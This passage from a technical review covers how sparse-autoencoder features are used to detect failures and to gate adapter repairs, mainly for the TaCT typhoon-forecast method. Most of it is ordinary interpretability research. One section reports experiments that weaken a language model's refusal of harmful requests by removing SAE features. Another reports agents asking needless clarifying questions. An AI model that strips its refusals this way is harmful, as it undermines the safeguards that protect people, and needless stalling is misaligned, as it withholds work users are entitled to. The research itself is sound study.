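Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they applied no correction. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on about 7,000 exam questions and found 255 features linked to wrong answers but not to uncertainty. A classifier trained on such features did little better than chance, and suppressing them one at a time changed accuracy by an average of 0.03 percentage points. When they moved the threshold between confident and uncertain answers to the median, only 7.5% of the features stayed in the category. They conclude that the features track errors without affecting the output. Many could equally be false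 positives, though probably not all, since most of those that left the category did so because they became linked to uncertainty as well.

Their more useful result came from 102 features linked to both. Three of these, all from one layer, predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.787 on held-out questions. But the model's uncertainty about its answer, which can be measured without an SAE, had an AUROC of 0.805.

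### Two failure detectors

*FailSAE* lets the failure labels shape the features themselves. Ma and colleagues read activations from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder, average the feature strengths over the whole image, and keep the 300 largest out of 49,152. A small network then predicts one of four outcomes: correct, an ordinary error, an error on a corrupted image, or an error caused by an attack. Training has three stages:

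1. Train the SAE on ordinary images to reconstruct activations, with no failure labels.
2. Freeze the SAE and train the predictor on 5% of the labelled data.
3. Train both together on another 5%, adding the prediction loss to the SAE's usual loss.

The AUROC for telling errors from correct outputs was 0.939 on CIFAR-10, the easiest dataset, and 0.814 on ImageNet, the hardest. The best competing method scored 0.917 and 0.776, and a predictor trained on the raw activations scored 0.776 and 0.646.

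That seems to contradict Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who found raw activations (0.929) as good as the 100 top-ranked features (0.927). But most of the SAE's lead over raw activations in *FailSAE* comes from the third stage, without which it falls from about 17 points to about 5. An SAE trained in the ordinary way, like the one in TaCT, adds much less.

Even the full system would produce many false positives if used as a gate. On ImageNet, a threshold that gives a true-positive rate of 95% also gives a false-positive rate of 64.6%.

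Ma and colleagues also compared the 1,000 features active most often when CLIP was right with the 1,000 active most often when it made an ordinary error. The number specific to particular classes of object fell from 703 to 586, and more of the features were shared by many classes or related to style. So failures are marked partly by the absence of features that should be active. A classifier can use that absence, but TaCT can't use it directly, because its gate and search work only with active features.

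Ahmed and colleagues' system, MIND, monitors robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They train an SAE on the policy's activations, again without failure labels, and then try to match each feature with a description from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They name a feature if the description is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active, and keep the name only if the same holds on attempts not used for naming.

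The monitor records whether each named feature is active, how often it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it has switched on and off. Logistic regression combines these numbers into a score, and three high scores in a row raise an alarm. Because the score is a sum, it splits exactly into a contribution from each named concept. For example, if the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl isn't, the monitor can report that the policy is closing the gripper too early.

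The table gives the AUROC for MIND and for a similar monitor that uses all the raw activations. π0.5, OpenVLA and LingBot-VLA are robot policies.

| Setting | Named features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| OpenVLA, simulated, three sets of tasks | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated, two tasks | 0.58 and 0.72 | 0.60 and 0.63 |
| π0.5, physical robot, two tasks | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.74 and 0.61 |

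Discarding every unnamed feature reduced accuracy only slightly, and with π0.5 in simulation it cut false alarms from 6% to 3% of successful attempts. On the physical robot, neither of these monitors was reliably better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, in which the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong.

The explanations were much weaker than the alarms. A language model explained each failure from the monitor's record, but on OpenVLA its explanations gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. The alarms also tend to come late, a median of 10 steps after onset on simulated π0.5. Features that appear only once a failure is under way may help a model recover, but they can't open a gate in time to prevent the failure.

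### Why an SAE misses rare patterns

All of these methods can find only features that the SAE has learned, and an SAE learns rare patterns worst. Suppose a pattern adds strength *a* to the activation along its own direction, on a fraction *p* of patches. Leaving it out of the SAE adds about *pa*² to the average reconstruction loss. Leaving out a typhoon pattern of strength 5 on 0.5% of patches adds 0.005 × 25 = 0.125, while leaving out a faint everyday pattern of strength 1 on half of all patches adds 0.5. With a limited number of features, training tends to favour the everyday pattern. The same averaging leads the base model to do poorly on typhoons, so the SAE is worst at representing the patterns that the repair most needs.

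Typhoons are probably common enough for an SAE to learn a feature for them, since GraphCast's SAE had a usable cyclone feature. An SAE is more likely to miss finer distinctions, such as whatever separates the storms a model forecasts badly from those it forecasts well. If that pattern occurs in a tenth of typhoon patches, the error from leaving it out drops to 0.0125.

Making an SAE larger helps it capture rare concepts, but only slowly. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites work by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, whose SAEs had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. Templeton and colleagues suggested that an SAE might need a billion features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

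### Features that drop out near the cutoff

Even when an SAE has learned a rare feature, the feature may not be active every time it should be. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this by paraphrasing texts and measuring how often features active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase, which they call sensitivity. They used TopK SAEs, the kind used in TaCT, trained on GPT-2.

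In the smaller SAE, with 3,072 features and *k* = 32, features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs had a sensitivity of 0.650. In the larger one, with 12,288 features and *k* = 128, the sensitivity of features in this range fell to 0.585. Features active on at least half of inputs had a sensitivity above 0.95 in both SAEs.

To see which change was responsible, they varied width and *k* separately. Width made almost no difference. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, even though the reconstructions improved.

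Allowing more active features makes rare ones less dependable, because the cutoff then falls further down the ranking, where the scores are nearly tied. A small change in wording can reorder them. With *k* = 128, the last score kept and the first one dropped were less than 0.01 apart on 54% of inputs, compared with about 10% at *k* = 32. One rare feature ranked 128th, 0.022 above the cutoff, and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

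Huang and colleagues then added a training penalty for features that are active on the original text but don't score clearly higher on the paraphrase than the features just below the cutoff. This raised the sensitivity of rare features on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, but a rare feature still dropped out nearly half the time. The penalty gave a small gain on the language model Qwen and none on Gemma, where fewer inputs had a near-tie at the cutoff.

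This experiment didn't test TaCT, but it suggests that TaCT could have the same problem. TaCT's SAE keeps up to 320 features per patch, many more than any SAE in the experiment, but it is applied to a different kind of model, and its scores may be farther apart. Huang and colleagues also left features active on less than 0.5% of inputs out of their averages because they had too few examples. Tropical cyclones cover about that share of the globe, so many of the features that matter for typhoons could fall below the limit. A comparable test of TaCT would make tiny changes to a typhoon map and check whether the same features stayed active.

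### Specialised SAEs

In late 2024, Muhamed and colleagues proposed training an SAE for a specific rare subject. They start with a general SAE and a small sample of text on the subject, search a large archive for similar text, and continue training the SAE on what they find. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to find 13.9 million tokens of related text. The resulting SAE had features for more of the rare physics words than an SAE trained further on the whole archive. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on similar text but worsened them on physics text in another format, so an SAE can overfit a small set of rare cases.

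They also changed how the losses combine. In place of the average they used a tilted loss:

L_t = (1/t) log[(1/N) Σ_i exp(t L_i)]

When *t* is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and as *t* grows it approaches the largest single loss. For four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, while the tilted loss with *t* = 1 is about 3.67. On a very small language model, tilting lowered the worst reconstruction errors and slightly raised the average error. Like reweighting, it also gives more weight to noise.

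The most practical test used a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it had learned to rely on gender. Muhamed and colleagues used SAE features to find and remove the gender information. Accuracy on the worst-served group, such as male nurses, rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with a general SAE and to 88.5% with a specialised one. When they also retrained the classifier, the two SAEs gave similar results, 89.0% and 89.5%. The specialised SAE therefore helped mainly without retraining, but a repair like TaCT always includes further training.

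More recent methods do more than choose better data. The third stage of *FailSAE* also continues training a general SAE, but uses failure labels in place of retrieved text. This made features more specific to particular classes, but reconstruction error rose from 0.0015 to 0.0019. Huang and colleagues' penalty instead makes existing rare features more dependable, rather than adding new ones.

### When the search finds nothing

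Sometimes no feature passes. The base model may not represent whatever sets the failures apart, or may represent it at a different layer. The SAE may have no feature for the pattern, or may spread it over several features that are each too weak to pass. There may also be too few failures for any feature to pass.

A classifier trained on the raw activations helps distinguish between these explanations. If it predicts failures on held-out cases, the information is present at that layer and the SAE features, or the search among them, missed it. SAE features can miss information that is present in the raw activations. In the physical-robot experiments, Ahmed and colleagues applied their naming rule to the part of π0.5 that generates movements. At the first step of generating a movement, no SAE feature qualified for a name, but individual values in the raw activation did, for four concepts on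 each task. A repair could then use the classifier as its gate, though it would be unclear what the gate responds to.

If the classifier fails too, the layer may lack the information, or the failure set may be too small. One way to check is to give the classifier an easier task with the same number of cases, such as telling typhoon maps from calm ones. If it fails at that too, the failure set is too small to show that the layer lacks the information.

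## How does a counterfactual test show which features matter?

A counterfactual test changes a feature and checks whether the model's error changes. The test is needed because a feature can be active whenever a model fails without contributing to the failure. In GPT-2, for example, a feature for the word "keys" marked most of the errors, but removing it did not restore the model's accuracy.

### Predicting, causing and repairing

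Aiming a repair with features involves three claims:

1. The feature predicts the error, meaning that it is more active when the model fails.
2. Changing the feature changes the error.
3. Training an adapter where the feature is active will repair the error.

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied five language models acting as agents in a small test environment. The models often asked clarifying questions when the request was already clear, such as which draft to send when only one fitted the description. In Gemma-2-2B, ten SAE features predicted these needless questions almost perfectly. But setting those features to values typical of cases where the model acted without asking turned only 7 of 78 questions into actions.

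The small size of the change may explain part of this. Zavattari and colleagues also tested a direction taken from a classifier on the raw activations. Moving it to its typical value did little better, changing 9 of 76 decisions, but moving it further changed 83% of them. They didn't try the larger change on the SAE features.

Changing a layer's activations can change a behavior even when restricting fine-tuning to the layers around it doesn't help. In all five models that Zavattari and colleagues tested, pushing the activation along one direction at a particular layer turned 72–100% of the needless questions into actions. They then trained one LoRA adapter on the layers around that point and another on every layer, using the same data. The restricted adapter was reliably better in only one model. In three others the unrestricted adapter did better, and in the fifth the restricted one passed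 in some runs and failed in others. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already found that, for facts stored in language models, the strength of the causal evidence for a location was unrelated to how well an edit there worked.

These experiments restricted training to certain layers, whereas a gate restricts it to certain inputs. A gated adapter may not need the second claim to be true, because it can add any vector to the activation. It could therefore correct the cases that a feature marks even if changing the feature itself does nothing. The counterfactual test adds evidence that the later layers respond to these features, and that some change at this layer would bring the output closer to the truth.

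### Zero, mean and upward

To change a feature from its strength *z* to a new strength τ, one can add a multiple of its decoder direction **d** to the activation:

h′ = h + (τ − z)**d**

As in the earlier steering example, the rest of the activation stays the same. Three values of τ are common. Suppose a feature has a strength of 3 on some input, and a mean strength of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1 across all inputs.

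| Edit | New strength | Change to the activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | −3**d** | Whether the output depends on the feature |
| Set to the mean | 0.5 | −2.5**d** | Whether its unusual strength here matters |
| Steer up by two standard deviations | 5 | +2**d** | What more of it would do |

For a rare feature, the mean is close to zero, so the first two edits are nearly the same.

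Setting a feature to zero can understate its role when other features carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's persona, found in a preliminary check that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to accompany. Steering a feature upward avoids this problem but can produce activations that the model would never produce by itself. A label that describes when a feature is active may also not predict what steering the feature will do. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), features whose label was about an AI disclaiming its abilities produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another.

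For weather, a global mean is a poor reference, because a normal level in the tropics in September differs from one over Siberia in January. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, estimated a normal level for each feature from storm-free days at the same place and time of year. They then changed the feature's strength *f* in GraphCast according to

f′ = f + (α − 1) max(f − f_normal, 0)

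If *f* is 3 and its normal level is 1, setting α to 0 returns the feature to 1, and setting α to 2 raises it to 5.

They returned individual features to normal at every step of 96-hour forecasts for seven storms that had intensified rapidly. Doing this to a feature associated with convection removed a median of 2.5 hPa of the storms' deepening, and doing it to a feature associated with low-level rotation removed 3.0 hPa. Control features that were active about as often worldwide had an effect below 0.1 hPa. This control is weaker than it looks, because inside the storms the control features reached only about 2% of the level of the convection features, so there was almost nothing to remove.

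GraphCast underestimates how much such storms deepen, so Gu and Last also tried amplifying the features. With the best α for each storm, amplifying the convection feature cut the error in minimum pressure by a median of 51%. But nobody knows the best α in advance. When Gu and Last chose it using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the unmodified forecast's 6.4 hPa. The rotation feature did much better, with a median error of 2.5 hPa against 6.5. Adding the average error of the other six storms to each forecast gave 2.3 hPa, but this corrects only the reported pressure and leaves the rest of the forecast storm unchanged.

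A feature can also matter a lot to the model without being linked to a particular failure. For example, setting one of the features that follow GraphCast's mesh to zero raised the error in 48-hour forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 19% worldwide. For a repair, we want features whose adjustment would improve the bad forecasts.

### Working back from the correct forecast

Ren and colleagues look for such features by working backward from the weather that actually followed. They search for the smallest change in feature strengths that would have made the model predict it.

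The idea comes from explaining the mistakes of classifiers. Let *z* be the feature strengths on one input, Dec the SAE's decoder, F the layers of the model after the SAE, and *y* the correct output. The search is then

minimise dist(z, z′) subject to F(Dec(z′)) = y

A classifier satisfies the constraint as soon as its output crosses into the right class. A forecast would have to match the real atmosphere in every number, which no small change in the features could achieve. Ren and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a cost:

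minimise ‖F(Dec(z′)) − y‖² + λ‖Δz‖₁, where z′ = z + 𝟙(z > 0)Δz

The first term is the squared error of the six-hour forecast. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute changes in feature strength, and λ sets its weight. The symbol 𝟙(z > 0) equals 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one, so only active features can change.

An L1 penalty leaves most features unchanged. It grows by λ per unit of change, starting from zero, so a feature changes only if that would lower the squared error by more than λ per unit. A penalty on squared changes would barely grow for a tiny change, so nearly every feature would change a little.

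Ren and colleagues repeat the search for each of their *m* = 438 typhoon samples and give feature *i* the score

s_i = (1/m) Σ_t |Δz_{t,i}|

They keep the *k* features with the highest scores. (This *k* is separate from the 320 features that the SAE allows to be active on each patch.)

### A worked example

Take a model with two features and the output 3z₁ + z₂. Both features have a strength of 1, so the model predicts 4, but the correct answer is 7. With λ = 1, the search minimises

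(3Δ₁ + Δ₂ − 3)² + |Δ₁| + |Δ₂|

Suppose that only the first feature changes. Setting the slope to zero gives 6(3Δ₁ − 3) + 1 = 0, so Δ₁ = 17/18, or about 0.94. The prediction rises to 6.83, which is still 1/6 too low because of the penalty. Raising the second feature would now lower the squared error at a rate of 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 per unit but increase the penalty by 1 per unit, so the second feature stays unchanged. The squared error and penalty add up to 0.97. If only the second feature changed, the lowest possible total would be 2.75.

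If we add a third feature with a weight of 10 and a strength of zero, the search gives the same answer as before, because it can't change inactive features. If it could, raising this feature by only 0.295 would nearly close the gap, with a total penalty of 0.30.

### What the scores can miss

Restricting the search to active features could matter for typhoons. A model may underestimate a storm because a feature that should have been active wasn't, and the search can never select that feature from such a case. It also can't select features that fall just below the SAE's cutoff. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), which Ren and colleagues cite as a basis for their method, uses nearly the opposite rule, letting the search add a concept missing from an image but not one that is already there. TaCT's restriction is practical, since an inactive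 feature couldn't open the gate anyway. Allowing all 15,360 features to change would also give the search many more ways to fit noise.

Features that tend to be active together cause a different problem. If two features each have a weight of 3, any split of the 17/18 between them is equally good. An even split gives each 0.47, so both could rank below a less useful feature that has no duplicate. If the second has a weight of 2.9 instead, the first gets the whole change and the second gets nothing, although it would have worked almost as well.

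The scores also depend on scale. When a single feature with weight *w* has to close a gap *g*, the best change is

Δ = g/w − λ/(2w²)

as long as this is positive. With a gap of 3 and λ = 1, a feature with a weight of 1 changes by 2.5, one with a weight of 3 by 0.94, and one with a weight of 10 by 0.295. If these features are active on different maps, the weakest gets the highest score, even though its change costs the most and leaves the largest error. When all three are active on the same map, the search correctly picks the strongest, so the ranking mixes two opposite tendencies. The 2021 method reduces the problem by scaling each concept by the largest amount of it in the data. Another option would be to rank features by how much their changes reduce the error.

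Because TaCT averages absolute values, the scores also ignore the direction of the change. A feature that has to rise by 1 on half of the maps and fall by 1 on the other half scores as high as one that has to rise by 1 on every map. An adapter would probably learn more easily from the second case.

Because the failure set contains no ordinary cases, a feature whose adjustment would improve the forecast on any day can rank as high as one that matters only in storms. Suppose one feature needs an average change of 0.9 on both typhoon and calm maps, while another needs 0.6 on typhoon maps and 0.05 on calm ones. TaCT would rank the first higher, and a gate on that feature would also open on calm days.

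The test may have selected some features for reasons unrelated to typhoons. Each sample is a map of the whole globe, and the published formula leaves out the index for patches, so it's unclear how much weight the area around the storm gets. One selected feature is labeled "Polar Vortex Edge Filamentation", which describes weather far from any typhoon. The label could be wrong, or the link could be indirect, but the feature might also have been selected because it corrects polar errors that occur on any map. Ranking features by how much more active they are on typhoon patches would take ordinary cases into account, but it ignores the forecast error, and in Ren and colleagues' ablation it led to slightly worse typhoon forecasts than TaCT.

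### Errors that do not belong to the model

TaCT's search runs on the SAE's reconstruction, so part of the gap it has to close between the prediction and the correct answer may come from the SAE. Suppose the correct answer is 7 and the model predicts 6, but it would predict 4 from the reconstruction. The search then has to close a gap of 3, and 2 of that comes from the SAE.

Ren and colleagues train the SAE to preserve the output of the later layers, but this safeguard works only if the remaining difference is small compared with the forecast error. Six-hour forecasts are fairly accurate, so even a small difference could account for much of the gap. Adding each change to the original activation, as in the formula for h′ above, would be safer because the model would then give exactly its usual forecast when no feature is changed.

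The search also inherits ERA5's bias toward weak storms. For the seven storms that Gu and Last studied, ERA5's minimum pressures were more than 40 hPa too high. And because the search uses only six-hour forecasts from an accurate starting point, it may miss features whose errors build up over later steps.

### An audit on multiple-choice questions

The most thorough comparison of prediction with causal influence is *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), which tested two Gemma 3 language models, with one and four billion parameters, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions covering common sense, science, medicine and other subjects. Multiple choice makes the model's preference easy to measure as a margin, which is the score the model gives the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong answer. A negative margin means the model answers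 wrongly.

Classifiers using up to 1,000 features at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the answer would be wrong, with an average AUROC of 0.715.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then tried to remove features that reflected the format of a question. They presented each question with three prompt templates and several orders of the answers, and measured how far each feature's activity depended on the template, the order, the letter of the correct answer, or the topic and length of the text. They dropped any feature that ranked in the top fifth on at least one of these four measures. This filter, together with requirements on how often and how consistently a feature was useful, cut 81,304 candidates to 2,205. From the best 300 they chose 55, mostly features whose decoder directions pointed consistently towards the correct answer or towards the strongest wrong one.

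They changed these features one at a time, each on up to ten test questions where it was most active. They tried setting each feature to zero, setting it to its mean, and steering it upward by one, two and four standard deviations. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen active features. The table shows the results for feature edits made on the text of the question or the answer options.

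| Result | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Right answers made wrong | 0.158% | 0.089% |

The selected features were clearly ahead on the first two measures, so the selection had found something. But in 41,280 edits, they corrected 35 answers and spoiled 36. The average change in the margin was close to zero because some edits raised it and others lowered it, and the direction of an effect was not stable when the template or the order of the answers changed. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edits and other differences, the selected features kept their advantage in margin only for edits on the answer options. At the last token of the prompt, random features moved the margin more than the selected ones.

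A large effect was no better a sign that a feature was useful. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting false answers. The features it selected moved the margin by an average of 1.76, more than ten times as much as those selected by their own method at the same position, but didn't correct detectably more answers. The format filter rejected 95.5% of these features wherever the adapted method had chosen them. They were also active on a median of 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the other features, so a gate on such a feature would be open most of the time.

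The audit covers two small models. It also changes one feature at a time, while TaCT's search can change many together, so the audit may understate what a group of features can do. Its results still suggest checking whether TaCT's changes go in a consistent direction. Nourbakhsh and colleagues measure the consistency of their predictive evidence by dividing the absolute value of its sum by the sum of its absolute values, and they require a ratio of at least 0.6. The same ratio would work for Δz. For example, changes of 1, 1, −1 and −1 give a ratio of 0, while four changes of 1 give a ratio of 1.

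### Matching interventions before comparing them

Even when changing a few features has the intended effect, the effect may not depend on those features in particular. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes edits that seemed to show that truthfulness had a specific location inside a language model. The evidence disappeared when the researchers used the best possible edits instead of the usual heuristic ones.

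Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, propose a protocol for testing such claims. Their experiments weaken a safety behaviour, a language model's refusal of harmful requests, by removing groups of SAE features. The alternative is dense steering, which shifts the whole activation along one direction. The protocol compares the two in three ways:

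1. Match them by effect, and compare how much each disturbs the activations and the model's other abilities.
2. Match them by the size of the disturbance, and compare their effects.
3. Match the layer and the set of available directions too, so that both methods make their changes in the same place.

On Gemma-2-9B, the first comparison found no clear difference in the behaviour itself. In the second, removing SAE features at one layer had an effect 7 to 10 percentage points larger than dense steering spread over every layer, for the same total disturbance. When Luo and colleagues applied dense steering at that one layer alone, its effect was 3 to 29 points larger than that of removing features. Dense steering kept most of this lead even when they confined it to directions that the SAE features could represent. The features' advantage in the second comparison would normally be evidence that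 they were a precise target, but here it seems to have come from concentrating the disturbance in one layer.

The feature edits kept a large advantage over all-layer steering on Llama-3.1-8B and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, but Luo and colleagues didn't run the same-layer comparison on either model. They also point out that the size of a disturbance is only a rough guide to how localized an intervention is, because a small change can affect computations throughout the model.

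Other checks caught results that would have looked like successes. Removing 1,600 randomly chosen features barely affected the target behaviour but cut the score on school mathematics problems from 0.70 to 0.38. Some strong edits produced garbled text that an automated judge counted as the target behaviour, so Luo and colleagues also required the text to be coherent. On the smallest model, one judge found the behaviour in 48% of responses after a large edit, while a second found it in less than 1%.

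For a weather model, one could compare a change to the SAE features with an unrestricted change of equal size to the activation at the same layer. If the unrestricted change reduced the typhoon error just as much, the test would give little reason to prefer those features. Checking that the altered forecast remains physically plausible would serve as the coherence check, and direct storm observations could provide a second reference alongside ERA5.

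### Controls for a sound test

A sound test of a method like TaCT would need several controls:

- Run the same search on maps without typhoons, from the same regions and seasons, and rank features by the difference between the two scores.
- Repeat the edits with random features that are about as strong inside the storms as the selected ones, and with random directions of the same size. Both are necessary. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that feature directions damaged unrelated tasks where random directions of equal size did not, so beating a random direction may only show that SAE features affect the model more than noise does.
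- Measure the side effects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the effect on the target by the average effect on everything else, and a ratio near 1 means that the edit is no more specific than general damage. That study also shows why the sign of an edit needs checking: its first steering code always pushed features upward, even where the learned direction was the reverse of the true one.
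- Choose the features, λ and the steering strengths on some storms, and report the results on others. Maps of the same storm should stay on the same side of the split.
- Train the SAE again from a different random start and repeat the test. Finding a feature with a similar decoder direction is not enough, because, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) argues, one also has to check that removing the matching features has the same effect on the output.
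- Compare any improvement with a simple correction of the average error.

These controls concern the first two claims. To test the third, one would train two identical adapters, one gated by the selected features and the other by random features that open the gate equally often, and compare them on new storms.

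## How does a gate confine the update to the chosen features?

Once they have chosen the features, Ren and colleagues place a single gated adapter after layer 18 of Baguan. Strictly speaking, the gate confines the update to certain inputs, not to certain features. When the gate is open, the adapter can change the activation in any direction, including directions unrelated to the features that opened the gate.

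### The gated forward pass

Write h_p for the activation at patch *p*, z_{p,i} for the strength of feature *i* there, C for the set of chosen features and β_i for the threshold of feature *i*. The gate is

g_p = 1 if z_{p,i} > β_i for at least one *i* in C, and 0 otherwise

and the new activation is

h′_p = h_p + g_p f_θ(h_p)

where f_θ is the adapter and θ stands for its trainable numbers. The remaining layers of Baguan, F, then turn the activations of all the patches into a forecast, F(h′). The adapter can be a LoRA module or a small feed-forward network. Ren and colleagues seem to have used a feed-forward network in their main experiments, since they say that removing the gate leaves a simple Adapter.

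The SAE worked through by hand earlier shows what the gate does. Its feature 1 has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose this is the only chosen feature, its threshold is 1.5, and the adapter adds 20% of the first neuron's value to that neuron.

- On the activation (2.0, 1.0, 0.1), feature 1 has a strength of 2.0. The gate opens and the activation becomes (2.4, 1.0, 0.1).
- On the activation (1.6, −1.2, 0), feature 1 has a strength of 0. The gate stays closed and the activation doesn't change. An ungated adapter would have raised the first number to 1.92.

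### Training the adapter

The procedure is:

1. Freeze Baguan and the SAE, and fix the chosen features and their thresholds.
2. Take a weather map from the archive and run Baguan up to layer 18.
3. Run the SAE's encoder on every patch, and set each patch's gate to 0 or 1.
4. Where the gate is 1, add the adapter's output to the original activation.
5. Run the remaining layers and compare the six-hour forecast with ERA5. The loss is the average absolute error over all grid points and variables, with less weight at high latitudes, where grid points cover less area.
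6. Compute the gradient for the adapter's numbers only, and adjust them.

Ren and colleagues repeat this for 6,000 steps on ERA5 maps from 1979 to 2021. The maps need no typhoon labels, because the gates select the patches. To make a forecast, the model follows the same path without the loss or the adjustment. It no longer needs the SAE's decoder, but the encoder has to run at every forecast step.

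### Why closed positions contribute nothing

The frozen layers before the adapter produce h_p, so h_p doesn't depend on θ. The feature strengths and the gate are computed from h_p, so they don't depend on θ either. By the chain rule, the gradient is

∂L/∂θ = Σ_p g_p (∂f_θ(h_p)/∂θ)ᵀ (∂L/∂h′_p)

The middle factor is how the adapter's output responds to its own parameters, and the last is how the loss responds to a change in the activation at patch *p*. When g_p is 0, the whole term for that patch is 0, however bad the forecast is there. A map on which every gate is closed has no effect on the gradient.

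Errors at closed patches can still affect the update indirectly. The later layers pass information between patches, so ∂L/∂h′_p includes the effect of patch *p* on the forecast everywhere else. If strengthening a storm worsens the forecast next to it, the gradient at the storm includes that effect. Training therefore discourages damage to the surroundings, at least on the training maps and over a single six-hour step.

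The gradient can't adjust the thresholds, because a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero everywhere else. *Dopamine* (2026), which gates a network's individual neurons instead of an adapter, gets around this with a smooth gate:

g = σ(s(z − τ)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here τ is the threshold and *s* sets how sharp the transition is. Because this function has a slope, training can move τ. The slope also avoids the abrupt jump of a hard gate, which gives a feature just above the threshold the full correction and one just below it none. With a threshold of 1.5 and *s* = 4, strengths of 1.4 and 1.6 give gates of 0.40 and 0.60. However, the gate never closes completely. A feature with a strength of 0 still gives a gate of 0.0025, so an adapter behind it would alter every input slightly.

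### What the gate protects

If every gate is closed, the output is identical to the base model's, whatever the adapter has learned. A penalty on the size of the update cannot guarantee this. Deleting the adapter also restores the base model.

For global weather maps, though, this guarantee may hardly ever apply. If a map had 1,000 patches and the gate at each patch were open 1% of the time, independently of the others, all 1,000 gates would be closed on about one map in 23,000. If each were open 0.1% of the time, all would be closed on 37% of maps. Real open patches cluster together, so more maps would have every gate closed. But one of the features that Ren and colleagues selected is labeled "Transient Waves", after disturbances that travel along the mid-latitude westerlies throughout the year. If the label is right, that gate could easily be open somewhere on the map on most days. The guarantee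 is more useful in a language model, where an entire prompt may contain no token that opens a gate.

When only some patches are open, the closed ones keep their activations at layer 18, but their forecasts may still change because later layers can pass information between patches. How far a change spreads depends on those layers. Many weather models are transformers, in which patches exchange information through attention, and some of these limit the exchange to local windows. In the cloud-forecasting model of *From Nowcasting to Forecasting* (2026), the windows span about 120 km at first and about 400 km in a later stage, and they shift from one block to the next. *Swift* (2025), a global weather model, shifts its windows at every other layer to widen the area that each patch draws on. If the windows move by half their width each time, a change can spread across one more window per block.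 Four blocks with 120 km windows could then spread it over a strip 480 km wide.

There is some indirect evidence that changes stay fairly local in Baguan over short forecasts. One of Ren and colleagues' baselines, LoReFT, adjusts activations only at the first 128 positions, and its typhoon forecasts were almost the same as the base model's. Ren and colleagues' explanation is that those positions may be far from the storms and that weather models mostly use nearby data. But LoReFT's adapter also had little opportunity to learn about typhoons, so the result doesn't measure how far a large change would spread.

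### Why the gate can move in a long forecast

The gate depends on the frozen model's activations before the adapter adds anything, so within one pass, training can't change which patches it opens for a given map. This is useful because one can run the frozen model over decades of weather before training and list every patch the repair will act on.

The advantage depends on adapting only one layer. With adapters at several layers, each gate after the first would depend on activations that earlier adapters had already changed.

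It also disappears after the first step of a longer forecast. Once the adapter has changed one output, the next pass starts from a different map, so its activations, feature strengths and gates can all differ. If the adapter deepens a storm, a cyclone feature may become stronger in the next pass and open the gate on more patches, deepening the storm again. MacMillan and Ouellette's steering of GraphCast produced a runaway storm at the largest setting, so such feedback is possible in principle. TaCT's loss covers only one six-hour step, so training never penalises it.

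If the base model's own 72-hour forecast never opens a gate, the repaired model is still guaranteed to give the same forecast. The first output is identical, so the second input is identical, and so on. Again, one can check this with the base model alone.

### One adapter for all the features

In TaCT, the chosen features determine when the adapter acts but not what it learns. The gate records only that some feature passed its threshold, not which one. The adapter receives the activation and applies the same weights to a patch whether "Tropical Cyclone Barotropic Core" or "Polar Vortex Edge Filamentation" opened the gate.

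Suppose the adapter is a single number, *b*, and acts on ten patches. Four are near a storm and need a correction of +2, and six are near the pole and need −1. With squared error, the best value of *b* is the mean, (4 × 2 − 6 × 1)/10 = 0.2, which is little use to either group. With TaCT's absolute error, the best value is the median, −1, which corrects the polar patches but makes the storm patches worse. A real adapter can respond differently to different activations, so it will do better than this. But a gate that opens on unrelated kinds of patches brings back, on a smaller scale, the conflict between corrections that it was supposed to remove.

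A separate adapter for each feature would avoid this:

h′ = h + Σ_{i∈C} 𝟙(z_i > β_i) f_i(h)

Each adapter would then train only on the patches where its own feature was strong. It would also have fewer examples to learn from, which is a serious drawback when the examples are rare.

Another option is to restrict the directions in which the adapter can write. *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (Kowsar, Medri and colleagues, 2026) penalises any part of an update that lies outside the decoder directions of task-related features. A second penalty holds other features near their original strengths, because keeping the update within the chosen directions doesn't by itself limit how far the other features move.

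### Setting the threshold

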